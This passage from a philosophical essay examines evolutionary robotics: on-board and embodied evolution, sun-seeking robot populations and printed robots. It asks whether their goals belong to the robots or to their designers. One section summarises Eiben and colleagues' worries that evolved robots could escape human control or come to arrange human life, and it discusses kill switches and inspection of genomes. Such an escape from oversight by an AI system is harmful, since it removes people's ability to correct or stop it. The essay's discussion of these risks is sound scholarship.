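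Both algorithms worked, and in a maze of narrow corridors the evolved robots outperformed a hand-designed Braitenberg controller, which got stuck in dead ends where its left and right sensors gave equal readings. Blending controllers worked better for seeking light and driving through the maze, but keeping separate populations worked better for patrolling. Karafotias and colleagues suspect that robots with a shared ancestry tended to follow the same paths and kept running into one another's trails.

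No person intervened during these runs, but formulas that people had written still determined which controllers survived. If a fault made the fixed light-seeker prefer shade, it would go on preferring shade. In a robot with on-board evolution, a controller that preferred shade would score badly and soon be replaced. Although nobody chooses this robot's turns, the designer's criterion works something like a standing order, and it has more influence over the working robot than it would if evolution had ended before operation.

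A defender can reply that the evaluator Soto and Sonnenschein asked about is now at least inside the robot, because the on-board algorithm counts reaching the light as a success. If the agent is the whole robot, including the algorithm, then on-board evolution resembles learning by trial and error, with the formula taking the place of pleasure and pain.

This is a fair point, and it makes the on-board robot a better candidate for having goals than the light-seeker. But this advantage doesn't depend on evolution, because a hand-written learning routine could use the same formula. The robot also doesn't depend on this particular standard. If someone reversed the sign of the formula, within a few hours the robot would seek shade just as persistently, without being harmed by the change.

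### Evolution spread across a population

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, wanted robots to evolve autonomously as well as perform their tasks autonomously. They built eight robots and put them on an electrified floor so that none had to stop and recharge. Each robot broadcast its genes at a rate that rose with its score, and robots that received them could adopt them. No central computer ranked the controllers. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the demonstration task was seeking light. The evolved controllers outperformed one that the engineers had designed by hand.

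Part of the motive was speed. Critics of evolutionary robotics had described a case in which a hundred generations would take about five years on one robot. Watson and colleagues pointed out that a hundred robots working at once would finish in 18 days.

The researchers had removed the central selector, so each robot decided with its neighbours which genes to pass on. But the robots still based that decision on a score that people had defined. The researchers acknowledged that any automated learning method needs feedback, and that finding good measures of an autonomous robot's behaviour remained a problem.

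Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier got rid of the score as well. Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, wanted robots to adapt to whatever fitness function was implicit in their surroundings, and Bredeche and Montanier (2013) state that their algorithm assumes no fitness function is available while the robots run. Every robot does the following:

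1. It drives under the control of its genome for a fixed time, and keeps broadcasting that genome to any robot within a short radio range.
2. Meanwhile it stores the genomes that it receives from others.
3. When the time is up, it deletes its own genome, however well it has done.
4. It picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly and starts again. If it has none, it stands still until a passing robot supplies one.

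Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, wrote that without a fitness function, picking individuals at random produces only genetic drift, in which traits spread or vanish by luck. The algorithm also picks at random, but it avoids drift because different robots store different genomes. If robots with one genome meet six others in a generation and robots with another genome meet two, the first genome gets three times as many chances to be picked. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, note that this advantage would disappear if every robot could hear every other, and they expect drift in that case.

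In one experiment, 100 simulated robots first evolved for 75 generations without needing energy. For the next 75, each robot had to collect food or it would stop and lose its genome. The number of active robots fell sharply at the change and then recovered, and the population died out in only 3 of 100 runs. Some robots evolved to drive towards food, although no formula gave them points for eating.

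To test whether the later genomes had succeeded only by chance, Bredeche and colleagues ran contests. They took one genome from each of ten generations, put ten copies of each into a fresh population, turned off mutation and let the copies spread for 100 generations. In more than a thousand contests, genomes from later generations tended to beat those from earlier ones, which is good evidence of selection.

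In another experiment, which bears directly on the light-seeking robot, Bredeche and colleagues put robots in an arena with a "sun" that gave them no energy or other benefit. The robots could sense its direction and distance, and it moved to the opposite side every 50 generations. The researchers varied the number of robots and the radio range, then classified a sample of the runs by eye. The robots gathered at the sun in 59 per cent of these runs, gathered away from it in 8 per cent, and died out in 20 per cent. Among populations of 50 or more, 85 per cent ended with all the robots heading for the sun. The sun was a good meeting place chiefly because other robots went there too.

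These robots seek light, though nobody rewarded them for it. On the selected-effect account, the function of going to the sun is to bring robots together, because that is why the genomes behind this behaviour spread. People supplied the sun, the sensors for it, the short radio range and the rule that deletes each genome on schedule, but they did not thereby decide what behaviour would evolve. Popa's claim that the ultimate goal is always the experimenter's is weakest here, because the experimenters wanted robots that could survive in unknown surroundings and let those surroundings determine what survival would involve.

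It doesn't follow that the goal belongs to the robot. Reaching the sun helps a genome spread to other robots, but the robot that gets there loses its own copy at a set time whether or not it met another robot. The robot itself doesn't benefit from arriving. A self-maintenance theorist would say that removing the designer's criterion has left a goal that doesn't belong to anyone.

The version with food is more promising because its robots come close to meeting Haselager's requirement that a goal serve the robot's own upkeep. They could sense their energy level, and one that ran out lost its controller, but no formula rewarded them for eating. However, the experimenters refilled stranded robots at the end of each generation, so a robot that failed to eat lost its controller but its body was unharmed. The simulated robots also didn't make or repair their own parts, so they lacked constitutive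 autonomy. Bredeche and colleagues later ran the algorithm on 20 physical e-pucks, but having real batteries and bodies would not by itself make the robots any more self-producing.

### Robots that come out of a printer

All these populations had a fixed set of bodies. *Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012) sets a higher standard, requiring reproduction to create new physical objects and selection to eliminate old ones. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had already begun to work towards this in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), which argued that artificial life needs full autonomy in design and fabrication as well as in power and behaviour, because only then could artificial creatures sustain their own evolution.

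Lipson and Pollack's program began with 200 empty designs. Mutations added, altered or removed bars, neurons and actuators, which are bars that a neuron can lengthen or shorten. A design's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved during twelve cycles of its neural network. After 300 to 600 generations, the researchers sent three of the winning designs to a machine that printed the bodies in plastic, which took 12 to 22 hours each. People then snapped in the motors. One printed robot moved almost exactly as far as the simulation had predicted, once the researchers allowed for its smaller size. The other two slipped on the floor and covered well under half the predicted distance.

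One of the robots was strikingly symmetrical, though nothing in the program rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical machines move in straighter lines and so get further. If so, symmetry was a new means to the goal the program rewarded, but Lipson and Pollack had chosen that goal. All the evolution took place in simulation, before anyone printed a robot.

The finished robots also had no sensors. They repeated a pattern of movements and could not react to anything, so as individuals they were less autonomous than a thermostat. The gain in autonomy was in the process that made them. Lipson and Pollack's claim makes sense for a lineage, which cannot keep evolving without engineers if it depends on them to build each generation. It is less convincing as a condition for an individual's autonomy, since a mule is normally sterile and will never contribute to its own evolution,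 but still wants food.

When two robots' genomes combine, the offspring may inherit a controller that does not fit its body. Lan, van Hooft and colleagues therefore argue in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) that each newborn robot needs a period of learning. They worked with three modular robots, a "spider", a "gecko" and their offspring, and gave each controller 1,500 one-minute simulated trials to learn to walk straight ahead. Running these trials on a real robot would have taken 25 hours, and much longer with repairs and recharging.

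The three real robots then walked towards a target and followed it when it moved, which they had never practised. They had learned to walk, but Lan and colleagues had built the steering into the controller by hand, so that joints on the side nearer the target pushed less hard.

Lan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no complete system for evolving real robots existed yet, although parts of one had been built. A 2005 machine could assemble a copy of itself, but the copy was identical, so selection had no variation to act on. A 2016 project produced a robot from the genomes of two parents, and a 2019 project could assemble robots automatically. Printers could not yet make a whole robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so an assembly arm had to add these from a stock of parts.

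Even in simulation, matching bodies to controllers remained difficult in 2025. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* reports that co-optimization algorithms did not reliably keep the bodies that could have performed best with a suitable controller. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues predicted that robots able to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade, which leaves about five years from the end of 2026.

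### Who would be in control

Eiben and colleagues call this kind of work "second order engineering". People build a system that builds robots, so they have less influence on the robots than if they built them directly. Eiben and colleagues are concerned about three dangers. The robots might multiply until they used up space, energy or materials. They might evolve harmful ways of doing an assigned task, such as dismantling houses for the stone. Or they might become so much more capable than people that they arranged human life, perhaps benevolently.

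The robot that dismantles a house is still pursuing the task that people gave it, by a means they would hate. Another of their examples is more relevant to whose goals a robot has. People grow fond of machines, so they might give extra energy to robots that happened to evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds, or avoid switching them off. Human affection would then determine which robots reproduced, although nobody had chosen charm as a criterion. This would be more like the way bees influence the evolution of flowers than the way farmers breed wheat.

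To keep control, Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where people could inspect each new genome, limit the numbers and stop the whole process with a "kill switch". They also suggest building in safe values, but warn that values can mutate, so someone would have to check that each new robot still had them. Because these measures apply human criteria to every generation, the population would be safer, but its evolution would be closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

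Robots can escape human control without gaining goals. Eiben and colleagues mostly keep the two separate when they discuss responsibility. They worry that serious harm might occur with no obvious person to answer for it. They adopt an account on which people have meaningful control if the system's behaviour follows human interests and an identifiable person understands how the system works and why it matters morally. They admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second condition, and that it is unclear how far its designers would be responsible for effects several generations later. Detailed records would help, and a computer can log every genome and its ancestry, which no one can do for wild animals.

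They also consider whether people might owe something to the robots. Evolved robots would reproduce and would not be simply the products of human design, so people might come to see them as a form of life and hesitate to use the kill switch. Reproduction is a doubtful basis for such concern, because a sterile animal such as a mule does not deserve less of it than a fertile one. It seems more relevant whether anything could go well or badly for the robot itself, and this might not be true of an evolved robot.

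### Timing or criterion

We can separate the effects of timing from those of the criterion by asking what would happen if someone deleted the scoring rule while the robots were working.

| Design | What changes during operation | What people supplied | Effect of deleting the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed light-seeker | nothing in the controller | a score for time on the lit patch | none |
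| Floreano and Urzelai | connection weights | rules of change; a score for time under the lit lamp | none on a robot already running |
| Karafotias and colleagues | controllers | three scoring formulas | controllers would drift |
| Watson and colleagues | genes | a score for the task | genes would spread regardless of performance |
| Bredeche and colleagues | genomes | rules for copying and deletion; radio range | there is no such rule to delete |
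| Lipson and Pollack | nothing once printed | a score for distance | none on a finished robot |

The designs of Karafotias and Watson, which evolve during operation, depend most on the designer's score. They need it continuously, whereas the fixed light-seeker needed it only before starting work. If early construction were what put a robot under its designer's control, designs that evolve during operation should depend on the score least.

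Karafotias's light-seekers and Bredeche's sun-seekers both evolved during operation, and an observer would see both groups crowding round a light. The criterion separates them by why that behaviour persists. If the radio stopped working near the light, sun-seeking would no longer spread genomes, so it should die out over the following generations. Light-seekers that each evolved their own controllers on board would carry on as before, because their formula rewards brightness.

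Timing does matter in another way, because only a robot that changes during its life could pass the test with the misplaced lamp and show that it had come to want light for its own sake. But a programmer could install that capacity to change before switching the robot on.

The source of the selection criterion therefore matters more than the timing of selection, at least for determining whose purpose the selection serves. But it doesn't settle everything, since nobody scores Bredeche's robots and they still have nothing to gain from the sun.
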